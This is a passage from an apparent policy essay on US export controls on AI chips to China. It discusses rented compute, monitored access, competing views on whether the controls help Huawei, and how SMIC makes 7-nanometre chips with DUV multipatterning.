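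Below that limit, renting comes closer to being a harmless substitute. A few hundred chips are enough to adapt an existing model or serve a modest number of customers. But 760 H200s are less than 0.3% of what McGuire counts in xAI's Colossus, the largest data centre operating when he wrote. Tan says that even INF Tech's 2,300 chips were far too few to train a new frontier model. A determined laboratory could get around any such limit by combining many small leases, using shell companies to hide who is renting. BIS has partly anticipated this by counting linked data centres as one. Even if the limit works perfectly, it makes renting safe only by excluding the large training runs that the leading Chinese laboratories most want to do.

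### Chips with built-in usage limits

A chip could also enforce restrictions itself. It might check that it was still in an approved place, stop working unless its maker renewed a digital licence, or block connections to clusters above a certain size. The H800's slow links were a crude step towards a limit on cluster size, since they made large clusters less efficient without preventing them.

In principle such a chip could replace an ordinary one for every permitted job, but permitted jobs are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. Training a model to translate contracts and training one to find software flaws involve much the same arithmetic, and the circuits have no information about the purpose. They can more easily detect how many chips are working together, where they are and perhaps who owns them. A limit on cluster size would hold back dangerous models, but commercial laboratories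 need large clusters too, so it would lower both scores in the table. The buyer would also have the chip in its own building, with plenty of time to look for a way round the restrictions.

This may be the least attractive candidate for a government that fears being cut off, because it would pay the full cost of owning chips that a foreign company, or the government behind that company, could still switch off.

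### More efficient algorithms

If a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with half the computation, it gains as much as it would from doubling its stock of chips. Nobody abroad can withdraw an idea once Chinese engineers understand it, so this substitute would be acceptable to Beijing but gives Washington no protection.

Researchers often combine the two factors into *effective compute*:

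effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a Chinese laboratory has 10,000 chips, an American one has 100,000 of the same kind, and the Chinese laboratory invents a method that is four times as efficient. It can now do work that would previously have taken 40,000 chips. If it publishes the method and the American laboratory adopts it, the American laboratory can do work that would have taken 400,000. The American laboratory still has ten times the capacity, but the Chinese laboratory can train much stronger models than before.

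Better algorithms do little to weaken export controls meant to keep America ahead, as long as everyone adopts them. But if the controls are meant to keep China from gaining a particular ability, such as automated cyberattacks, better algorithms weaken them because China then needs fewer chips to gain that ability, even if America stays ahead.

Better algorithms have not removed the need for chips so far. McGuire rates China as at least equal to the United States in algorithmic innovation, yet he reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in December 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Laboratories evidently combine better algorithms with more chips to build stronger models, instead of using the algorithms to build the same models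 with fewer chips.

### Could monitored access be the harmless substitute?

All this assumes that Washington objects to powerful AI in China as such. But many of the reasons officials give are about particular uses, especially military use and surveillance. If those uses are the real worry, most Chinese demand is harmless, and a supplier who could check what customers were doing could serve the harmless ones and refuse the rest. Monitored access would then be a substitute like HFCs, which met the demand for CFCs without the harm that prompted the restrictions.

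American policy already reflects part of this idea. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a scheme for sending chips to vetted data centres abroad. BIS called AI a "quintessential dual-use technology" in the rule and listed benefits such as monitoring patients remotely and tailoring lessons in places without enough teachers. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

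Tan adds two reasons why Washington might prefer Chinese companies to keep renting. The first is that the United States could see what they run. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means, and American law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners from American providers. The second is that the United States could quickly cut off access if Chinese AI became more threatening, though Tan warns that it can do so only once.

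Monitoring works better for some jobs than others. If a Chinese hospital uses a model that stays on the provider's servers, the provider can monitor its use and cut off service. But the provider may see nothing suspicious while a Chinese laboratory trains a general-purpose model on the same servers, and the dangerous use may come a year later on a computer in China. A model good enough to write commercial software is likely to be useful to a military too.

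A deeper problem is security of supply. A customer with monitored access needs someone's permission every day, whereas the owner of a refrigerator filled with HFC-134a can keep food cold without it. Much of the computing capacity under construction in Southeast Asia is for Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years. Under the rule of November 2026, data centres that already provide significant compute to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. A few days before the rule, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) described Chinese companies' concern that a bill in Congress would end their access.

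Supplies of purchased chips were no more dependable that week. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. American policy may not have been the cause, but a Chinese customer planning a data centre faces much the same uncertainty either way.

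Washington can end monitored access, which makes it safer for Washington but means Beijing can't rely on it. Better monitoring and a faster way to cut off access would reduce the harm Washington fears, but would also make the service less valuable to China. Tan suspects that Chinese companies already prefer data centres in other countries to American ones because US agencies have less power to collect intelligence there.

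Still, the objection has some force. Chinese companies have rented something like a million H100-equivalents despite the risk, so they clearly find insecure compute useful. A company that has to release a model this year may reasonably accept that risk. A government has to plan for a breakdown in relations, when it would need the chips most and be most likely to lose them. Monitored access can therefore be a decent substitute for many Chinese companies but a poor one for the Chinese state. To change that, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it would cut off access only for specified misuse. Such a promise would be hard to believe, because Washington has changed the rules on AI chips almost every year since 2022.

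### A shared limit and a denial

The two policies also differ in whom they restrict. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage to the ozone layer whichever country releases it, and that damage harms every country. Each member of the Montreal Protocol gained when another found a substitute, so it made sense to promise developing countries help in obtaining one. With AI chips, the harm depends on who owns them. Washington does not object to H200s in Texas, and the January 2026 rule even protects American customers from delays caused by exports to China. If the aim is to stay ahead, as McGuire describes it, any Chinese gain that American companies don't match is a loss for the United States.

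The ozone treaty's trade restrictions put pressure on countries outside it, but a country could escape them by joining and accepting limits that also applied to other members. China has no equivalent way out of the chip controls. They don't limit how much compute American companies may use at home, so there is no shared limit for China to accept.

After the November rule, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the controls "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the same day (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state, and the ministries have an interest in presenting China as the victim. But the threat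 is credible, because Beijing has retaliated before. When Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Tan says American tariffs also played a part, and that both sides later suspended the measures for a year.

A government in this position wants a substitute that its rival can't take away, so a domestic chip may be worth more to Beijing than its speed suggests. It is also the hardest substitute for Washington to monitor.

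One of the two differences from the ozone case could exist without the other. Suppose the United States and China agreed to the same ceiling on their largest training runs. Better chips and algorithms would still make the ceiling easier to break, so compute would be no easier to separate from its dangers. But each government would have a reason to accept inspection of its own laboratories and to want the other's to stay under the ceiling, just as members of the ozone treaty had a reason to want one another to succeed. China gives up nothing it values by evading the present controls.

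## Three views of what the chip controls do

The controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own AI chips, but deny them the machines, memory and foreign factories that would help them do it. Observers disagree about which effect is larger. Some think the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking by giving Chinese factories a captive market. Others think they have held back Chinese AI, because demand alone can't produce a good chip. A few think China had already decided to make its own chips, so the controls changed the speed and cost of the project but not its aim.

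### The controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

In May 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taiwan that the export controls had failed. His main evidence was that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years (Axios, 2025). According to DW, he said companies unable to buy the leader's chips would use the "second best". In China, the second-best chips were usually Huawei's.

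Huang's argument depends on what happens after a cloud company that would have chosen Nvidia buys from Huawei instead. Huawei can then promise its factories steady work for years. Steady work matters more in chipmaking than in most industries, because a factory costs billions before it sells anything and engineers learn to reduce defects by making many wafers. Revenue from these orders also pays for the next chip design. The Chinese government has a stronger case for spending public money on chipmaking too, since nobody can now argue that buying abroad would be cheaper. The Standard's *Nvidia says US export controls on AI chips to China* describes heavy Chinese investment in a supply chain that doesn't depend on foreign manufacturers. In Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025), Huang credits the controls with giving Chinese companies "the spirit,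 the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

Software could add to the effect. Developers write most AI programs for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia has been refining since 2007. A program moved to another maker's chip may run slowly or fail, and the maker often learns of the fault only when a user complains. A Chinese laboratory that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to put up with this. If it has to use Huawei's Ascend chips, its engineers will report the faults and rewrite the slow parts, making the switch easier for the next laboratory. But a laboratory can also avoid switching by renting Nvidia chips abroad, as many have.

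The history of CFCs supports Huang's claim that the controls increase demand for Chinese chips. DuPont shelved its CFC substitutes until restrictions on CFCs made it likely that customers would buy them. Chinese chipmakers had a similar problem when their customers could choose Nvidia. But the Montreal Protocol never stopped DuPont from buying the equipment to make HFCs, while the US government restricts both American chips and the tools for making Chinese ones. The CFC case is therefore a poor guide to how many of the extra orders Chinese factories can fill.

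Huang was still making the argument in December 2026, in prepared remarks for two House committees. He said that restricting American suppliers could leave Huawei with a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technology and standards, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He compared this to American mistakes over 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. The comparison fits his argument a little awkwardly, because Huawei did much of its 5G work while it could still buy American chips, which shows that a Chinese company can become a formidable rival without an embargo. His argument is stronger if he means that foreign customers will choose Huawei when no American company competes for their business. In December 2025, though, McGuire found no evidence of a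 large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated.

Huang sells the product that the controls restrict. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Nvidia wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion in April 2025, after Washington began requiring licences for its sales to China. The next month, Huang told investors that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies. *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column in The Straits Times, says ordinary self-interest used to be enough to explain his advocacy. Huang resigned amid a scandal in November 2026 and returned 11 days later, and members of Congress are asking whether a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence influenced Nvidia's position on China. In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee,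 *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that members of the Trump administration share Huang's view, and McGuire writes that worry about Huawei as a rival was one reason for allowing H200 sales. But in his Senate statement of 3 December 2026, Huang left out the claim that the controls backfire. He argued only that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. His opponents could accept most of that, but they disagree with him about whether selling China an older chip would put America's lead at risk.

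Nvidia's loss of market share is weaker evidence of progress in Chinese chipmaking than it sounds. If Nvidia sells 95 chips in China and local companies sell five, a rule that cuts Nvidia's sales to five reduces its share to 50% without any improvement in Chinese chipmaking. Local companies did sell many more chips. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that Chinese buyers would receive about 1.9 million Huawei Ascends in 2024 and 2025, and the same number of Nvidia's H20s and similar chips, which fits Huang's 50%. But Huawei did not necessarily make those Ascends in China. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, so that was enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. Much of Nvidia's lost market share may therefore have gone to Huawei chips with dies made in Taiwan.

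### The controls hold Chinese AI back

McGuire starts with Huawei's supply constraints. Huawei can't use TSMC or other foreign factories, so it depends mainly on SMIC, which equipment controls had kept at 7 nanometres when he wrote. Nvidia released its last 7-nanometre AI chip in 2020. McGuire also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

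If that estimate was right, more orders would not have helped Huawei, because it already had more customers than chips and was short of memory stacks. This is the most serious problem for Huang's argument, at least in the short run. A captive market gives Huawei a reason to expand, but it can expand only as fast as it can obtain the scarcest part.

The leading chips also keep improving. McGuire compared the product plans that Nvidia and Huawei published in 2025. The best American chip then had about five times the total processing performance of Huawei's best, and he expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. Under Huawei's plan, the two Ascend 950 chips due in 2026 would have less processing performance than their predecessor, the 910C. McGuire suggests that SMIC was struggling to make good AI chips in quantity, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the earlier ones.

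Huawei's strategy is to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Its output of computing power would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He adds that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. His scenario already includes a fivefold increase over those two years, so a hundredfold increase would mean twenty times as many chips as he assumed for 2027, which would raise Huawei's output from 2% of Nvidia's to 40%.

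These are forecasts, and they rest partly on company roadmaps, which companies also use to promote their products. But McGuire gave Huawei generous production figures and assumed that Nvidia's growth would slow, and both assumptions work against his conclusion.

#### What three million H200s would add

McGuire was responding to Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. He estimated that sales of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

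A rough calculation shows why. McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek who found that an Ascend 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, which is close to the H200 except for its slower memory. By that measure, three million H200s would do the work of about five million 910Cs:

3,000,000 ÷ 0.6 = 5,000,000

In McGuire's generous scenario, Huawei makes only two million chips in 2026, half of them 950s with lower rated performance. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the H200s equally, each would have 750,000. A company that put all its H200s in one place would have nearly three times the capacity of Colossus, then the largest data centre.

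McGuire's scenario of three million chips would have taken about 9% of Nvidia's computing power for the year, a smaller share than the 20% to 25% of revenue that China provided before the controls. Still, three million looks high. If Chinese companies had spent the whole $50 billion that Huang gave as the size of their market, they would have paid less than $17,000 per chip, well below the usual price of an H200. Actual sales were far smaller. According to EconoTimes, H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026. Sales in the next quarter were $2.4 billion, the last before Nvidia stopped shipping. McGuire's figure is therefore better evidence of how much computing power the controls can withhold than of the effect of relaxing them.

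#### Why the controls may matter more later

In CSIS's paper, Harithas also thinks the controls will hold China back, but he expects most of the effect to come later. He thinks national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the Americans. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. But the largest American training runs when he wrote used about 100,000, far fewer than China had. He thought China might also keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000, by combining modified Nvidia chips, smuggled chips and Huawei's.

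By 2030, however, he expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips if current trends continue, too many for an improvised collection to supply. On this account, an imperfect embargo is enough for Washington as long as the number of chips needed to stay at the frontier rises faster than China's ability to find them.

His totals probably overstate China's position in the near term. About 1.9 million of the 4.6 million chips are H20s or similar models, and the H20 is poor at training. Another 790,000 are A800s and H800s, which are much better at training, but ChinaTalk counted only about 237,000 of those. If ChinaTalk's figure is right, China could still have built a cluster of 100,000 good training chips, but not one of 500,000 without relying heavily on Ascends, H20s or smuggled chips.

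Harithas also warns against assuming that China will follow the American route. Chinese researchers might find algorithms that need much less computing power, or develop new kinds of chip in areas where the controls are weak. He points out that BYD became a leader in electric cars without first mastering the petrol engine. He acknowledges that China could also bet on the wrong technology.

#### Who supports strict controls

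Supporters of strict controls have interests too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that America should not sell China chipmaking equipment or powerful chips. Anthropic's models compete with Chinese ones, and every H200 that goes to Alibaba uses memory and factory time that could have been used to make a chip for an American customer.

The controls have support from both parties in Congress. Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, records the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of endangering national security for profit and said that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Neither opening statement addressed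 the possibility that restricting chip sales helps Huawei. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has put more emphasis on chipmaking equipment. He told senators in June 2026 that controls on it were crucial to an American lead that "has to be sustained" (ABC News).

Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang told the committee he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. A smuggled chip helps a Chinese laboratory and may also take a sale from Huawei. Smuggling therefore weakens both the effect McGuire wants from the controls and the one Huang fears.

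### China had already chosen self-sufficiency

Huang and McGuire both treat Washington's decisions as the main influence on Chinese chipmaking. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, gives more weight to Beijing's decisions. He points to the $47 billion state semiconductor fund that China launched in May 2024, which he describes as the latest step in a longer effort to become self-sufficient. It was the third such fund, and the first dates from 2014. Mueller also notes that the Communist Party has discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

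Even if Beijing had already decided that China should make its own chips, the controls could still have sped up or slowed down the effort and changed its cost. Losing access to EUV machines and TSMC makes the project slower and more expensive. But Chinese companies were happy to keep buying from Nvidia, which made Beijing's goal harder to reach. Mueller argues that cutting off these customers only helps the party get the self-sufficiency it wants. So he agrees with Huang that the policy is backfiring, though he thinks China would have wanted its own chips anyway.

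Events in 2026 support Mueller's account of Beijing's priorities. The Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that Beijing was already encouraging companies to use domestic chips by the time Trump allowed H200 sales. Nvidia said in a financial filing that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200 products for which it held American licences. This is a problem for Huang's proposed remedy, because if Beijing itself will protect Huawei from Nvidia, Washington can't remove that protection by allowing sales. Beijing's behaviour also supports Huang's diagnosis, since it would have little reason to keep out H200s that took no business from Chinese chipmakers.

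Huang could reply that Beijing turned against Nvidia because of the controls. After Washington restricted the A100, the A800 and then the H20, a prudent government would not want its companies to depend on the H200. China's conduct in 2026 therefore can't show what it would have done without the controls.

Mueller is committed to open global markets in digital technology and rejects the idea that AI development is a race with a finish line. He compares the chip controls to American attempts in the 1990s to restrict cryptography, which the government abandoned under pressure from businesses and civil society. The comparison suits algorithms and model weights better than hardware, because anyone can copy encryption software once it has left the country, while only a few companies can build the factories that leading chips require. He also accuses a few large American companies of supporting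 the controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors. That may be a reason to be wary of a laboratory's lobbying, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic in McGuire's forecasts.

### How China can make more chips and still fall behind

Huang and McGuire could both be right, because Huang looks at the strength of Chinese chipmakers and McGuire looks at how much computing power Chinese laboratories have compared with American ones. In McGuire's generous scenario, Huawei's output of computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's to 2% in two years, even as its own production rises fivefold.

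A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose that China's output of computing power doubles every year, while the amount used in the largest training runs keeps growing at McGuire's rate of 4.2-fold a year. Both start at 1:

| Year | Chinese output | Compute in the largest training run | Output relative to need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 4.2 | 48% |
| 2 | 4 | 17.6 | 23% |
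| 3 | 8 | 74.1 | 11% |

After three years, Chinese factories produce eight times as much, but the share of the need they can meet has fallen to a ninth of what it was. The growth rates are illustrative, and the result depends on the gap between them. If a shortage of electricity or money slowed American training runs so that they grew less than twofold each year, China would start to catch up even if its factories' output grew no faster than before.

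The controls also help Chinese chipmakers partly by making work harder for Chinese AI laboratories. Huawei and SMIC get customers who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. DeepSeek and ByteDance get worse chips, or fewer of them, and their engineers spend time on problems that American laboratories don't have.

Harithas thinks China can keep up for now by concentrating its chips, but will struggle when a frontier model needs millions of them. Huang worries about a later stage, when Chinese factories have grown in a protected market and can supply those millions. If both are right, the controls will do little at first, then hold China back, and may eventually help create a rival. Nobody knows how long they would hold China back. It could be decades if China can't replace EUV, or only a few years if it can.

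How much that matters depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive. Harithas describes American strategy as an attempt to be first to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence within the middle period may gladly accept a stronger Huawei in the 2030s if the controls help America get there first. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually for decades, with companies gaining and losing market share as they do in other industries, has more reason to worry about Huawei. Mueller roughly holds this second view, which helps explain why he sees so little benefit in the controls.

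Washington can also set different rules for chips and for the machines that make them. Refusing to sell chips creates demand for Huawei's, while refusing to sell machines limits how much of that demand Huawei can meet. Huang's argument is therefore mainly an objection to restricting chips. A government that accepted it could allow H200 sales and still keep EUV machines out of China, so that Huawei faced competition without getting better tools. The January 2026 rule came close to this. Amodei would restrict both, because imported chips would help Chinese laboratories at once, whatever their effect on Huawei. The compromise also depends on Beijing letting the chips in, and it has admitted only some of them.

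### What would show who is right

McGuire's case depends most on the quality of Chinese manufacturing. He expects the controls to keep SMIC at or near 7 nanometres, where guaranteed orders would give it more practice at making outdated chips. If SMIC keeps moving to denser nodes at a reasonable cost, the limits on chipmaking machines are weaker than he thinks. A single advanced chip would be weak evidence of such progress, because a factory can make a few good chips while discarding most of each wafer.

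Comparing how many chips Huawei finishes with how many it sells would help show whether it lacks customers or components. If it sells every chip it can finish and buyers are still waiting, letting Nvidia sell H200s would take little business from it in the short run. Unsold Ascends would support Huang's argument, because they would mean that American competition could slow Huawei's growth. The source of the parts also matters, because dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea can raise Huawei's sales for a year or two without making China more self-sufficient.

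The performance of Chinese models is hard to interpret, though it ought to be the best test of the controls, which are ultimately about AI. A Chinese model that comes close to the leading American ones might mean that the controls have failed, but it might also mean that its developers rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia or found a more efficient way to train. Only a model trained on domestic chips would be good evidence for Huang's claim about Chinese chipmaking, and even then it would matter how much longer the training took than it would have on Nvidia chips.

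The hardest disagreement to settle is over what would have happened without the controls. Dugoua could compare CFC substitutes with chemicals outside the ozone treaty, but researchers cannot observe a China that kept buying Nvidia's best chips after 2022. A rise in Huawei's output since then fits both Huang's view that the controls caused it and Mueller's view that much of it would have happened anyway. It also fits McGuire's view, if output would have risen faster with EUV machines. Deciding between these views requires looking at what the Chinese government was already funding before the controls, and at what Chinese companies were choosing to buy.

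## How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips without the best machines

SMIC never received the EUV machine it ordered, so it makes its most advanced chips with DUV machines and many extra manufacturing steps. By late 2025, this method could fit as many transistors into a given area as a TSMC process that uses EUV. Outsiders find it harder to tell how many of those chips work and what they cost. Both matter more for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips are much larger and therefore more likely to contain a defect that ruins them.

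### Printing lines finer than one exposure allows

The *pitch* of a pattern is the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, shine light through a layer of water and can print a pitch down to about 80 nanometres in one exposure, but SMIC's newest chips have parts at a pitch of 32 nanometres.

If a factory closes that gap by splitting the pattern between exposures, the machine must place the second set of lines exactly between the lines of the first. Another form of multipatterning avoids this by printing one coarse set of lines and multiplying them with thin films. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a report for SemiAnalysis, concluded that SMIC uses films for its *fins*, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry a transistor's current. The steps are:

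1. The factory prints and etches temporary ridges at a pitch of 128 nanometres, well within a DUV machine's ability.
2. It coats everything with a thin, even film, then etches straight down to clear the film from the flat surfaces. A wall of film remains on both sides of each ridge.
3. It removes the ridges and leaves the walls. There are now twice as many lines, at a pitch of 64 nanometres.
4. It etches this pattern into the layer below to make new ridges, then repeats the coating, etching and removal. The pitch is now 32 nanometres.
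5. It uses the last set of walls as a stencil to etch the fins into the silicon.

The sequence needs only one exposure to make the lines. Engineers call it *self-aligned quadruple patterning*, "self-aligned" because the sides of the existing ridges fix the position of each new line. Ahmad and Wagner inferred the scheme from microscope images of a finished chip. The processor cores alone were also consistent with a more unusual arrangement with two different ridge spacings, but a memory circuit on the same chip made the 128-nanometre grid more likely.

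### What the extra steps cost

Small errors in the first ridges carry through to the final lines. If ridges meant to be 40 nanometres wide come out at 42, the fins sit 32, 34, 32 and 30 nanometres apart instead of an even 32. Ahmad and Wagner found similar unevenness in the chip's finest wires, whose widths alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres, and took it as a sign that SMIC had used quadruple patterning there too.

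The film method also produces only long parallel lines. The factory has to cut them to form a circuit, which takes additional exposures, and a cut a few nanometres off can sever the wrong wire.

The extra exposures take up time on scarce machines. If a layer needs three exposures on a DUV machine but only one on an EUV machine, and both run at the same speed, the DUV machine can finish only a third as many wafers on that layer. SMIC must then buy more machines or accept lower output, and export controls limit what it can buy. It also needs more coating and etching equipment, and a separate mask (the plate that carries the pattern) for each exposure.

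The effect on *yield*, the share of dies that work, builds up the same way. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the dies that reached them, the factory would lose 26% of its dies in those steps. Wiring is the riskiest part. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node*, errors in the transistor layers tend to reduce performance gradually, but errors in the wiring can make yield collapse once the misalignment passes a certain point.

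### From 14 nanometres to N+3

SMIC began volume production at 14 nanometres in November 2019. Its next process, N+1, was its first at 7 nanometres. In 2022, SemiAnalysis and TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart for clients, both reported that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips. SMIC therefore moved from 14 to 7 nanometres in about three years, and did much of the work before the general export rules of October 2022.

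Huawei needed a factory like this after the restrictions cut it off from TSMC in 2020. It had been one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first for its 5-nanometre process, N5. Huawei then bought phone chips from the American company Qualcomm, which could sell it only versions limited to 4G networks. In 2023 Huawei returned to its own designs with the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC made on an improved 7-nanometre process, N+2. The phone that used the chip caused alarm in Washington, although SMIC's process was less advanced than the one TSMC had used to make Huawei's Kirin 9000 three years earlier.

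Huawei used N+2 for two more phone chips. Press reports in February 2024 predicted that SMIC would reach 5 nanometres that year, but its next process, N+3, did not appear until November 2025. SMIC used it to make the Kirin 9030 for Huawei's Mate 80 phones. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC developed N+3 with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools.

Chip designers build most of a processor from *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits of equal height laid out in rows. SMIC cut cell height from 252 nanometres in its N+2 process to 228 in N+3, and the spacing between transistor gates from 63 to 57. Together, these changes let about 22% more cells fit in the same area. Huawei used the space for an extra processor core, more graphics units and larger caches, and kept the chip about the same size.

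### What the teardowns found

Ahmad and Wagner's team cut open a Kirin 9030 and compared it with the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 are both improved versions of earlier 7-nanometre processes, but only TSMC could use EUV.

| | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing between gates | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 228 nm | 240 nm |
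| Pitch of the finest wires | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The gates are equally far apart on SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6, so SMIC's 5% lead in density comes from its shorter cells. SMIC saves height partly by placing an electrical contact directly over the working part of each transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6. SMIC's fins are also taller and narrower than TSMC's, and closer to the ideal shape. These features took skilled engineering, and N+3 is more than a crude copy of an old TSMC process.

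The comparison with Intel is less useful. The finest wires in N+3 are closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop processors, which have a minimum pitch of 36 nanometres. But Intel runs the power supply through the back of the wafer, so the wires on the front can be further apart. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* also reports that N+3 is 38% less dense overall than the Intel process.

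SMIC needs quadruple patterning for its finest wires, while TSMC needs only double patterning. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC's N+3 process does not match TSMC's N6 on cost or maturity. They infer this from the complexity of the process, because they cannot tell from a purchased chip how many others the factory discarded.

The Kirin 9030 also uses much more power than the best current phone chips, but SMIC is only partly responsible. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's small power-saving cores does 20% more work on 1 watt, making it more than five times as efficient. However, Apple uses newer TSMC processes than N6, and its core designs are several generations ahead of Huawei's. Someone would have to make the same design at both SMIC and TSMC to measure the efficiency of SMIC's process alone. The Helio G99 isn't a fair comparison because it is a simpler chip about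 a fifth of the size, built for phones that cost around $100.

TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* identified the process in December 2025 and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Rajesh Krishnamurthy, a TechInsights analyst, wrote in a comment quoted by Tom's Hardware that the process was likely to have significant yield problems, particularly because its wires are tightly packed. The company's later, more detailed *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* repeats the comparison with 5 nanometres.

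Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's N5 at roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre, so SMIC's N+3 is about 18% less dense than a process Huawei was using in 2020. SemiAnalysis and TechInsights compete for the same clients, and SemiAnalysis disparaged TechInsights in its report, so neither had a reason to go along with the other's findings.

### How much further SMIC can go with DUV

Ahmad and Wagner expect that SMIC could match N5's density with its next process, N+4, by making the cells shorter still and moving the gates closer together. Two more layers of wiring might then need quadruple patterning. They think each change is plausible on its own, but that combining them would be harder and slower than the step from N+2 to N+3, and would leave less room for error. A further process, N+5, could reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre if SMIC moved power wiring and some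 contacts to the back of the wafer, as Intel has begun to do. This would cost much more than reaching that density with EUV.

Epoch AI likewise expects SMIC to remain at about the density of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. TSMC plans to introduce a 1.6-nanometre process by 2028 and a 1.4-nanometre one by 2029, so Epoch AI thinks TSMC's best process will stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's.

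Huawei's answer is to stack layers of logic, a design it calls LogicFolding. This shortens the wires between transistors and fits more transistors into the same package area. Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million transistors per square millimetre, but that figure counts the transistors in every layer, so it doesn't show that SMIC will get past its limits. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a stacked AMD accelerator of 2026 reaches 460 million when counted the same way. Stacking can make up for some of SMIC's disadvantage in lithography, but TSMC's customers can stack denser layers.

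### Why Huawei made its AI dies smaller

The Kirin 9030 measures about 140 square millimetres, while the two logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C measure about 665 each. Huawei shrank the two dies to about 400 square millimetres each for the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

A standard formula shows why the size of a die matters so much:

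yield = exp(−area × defect density)

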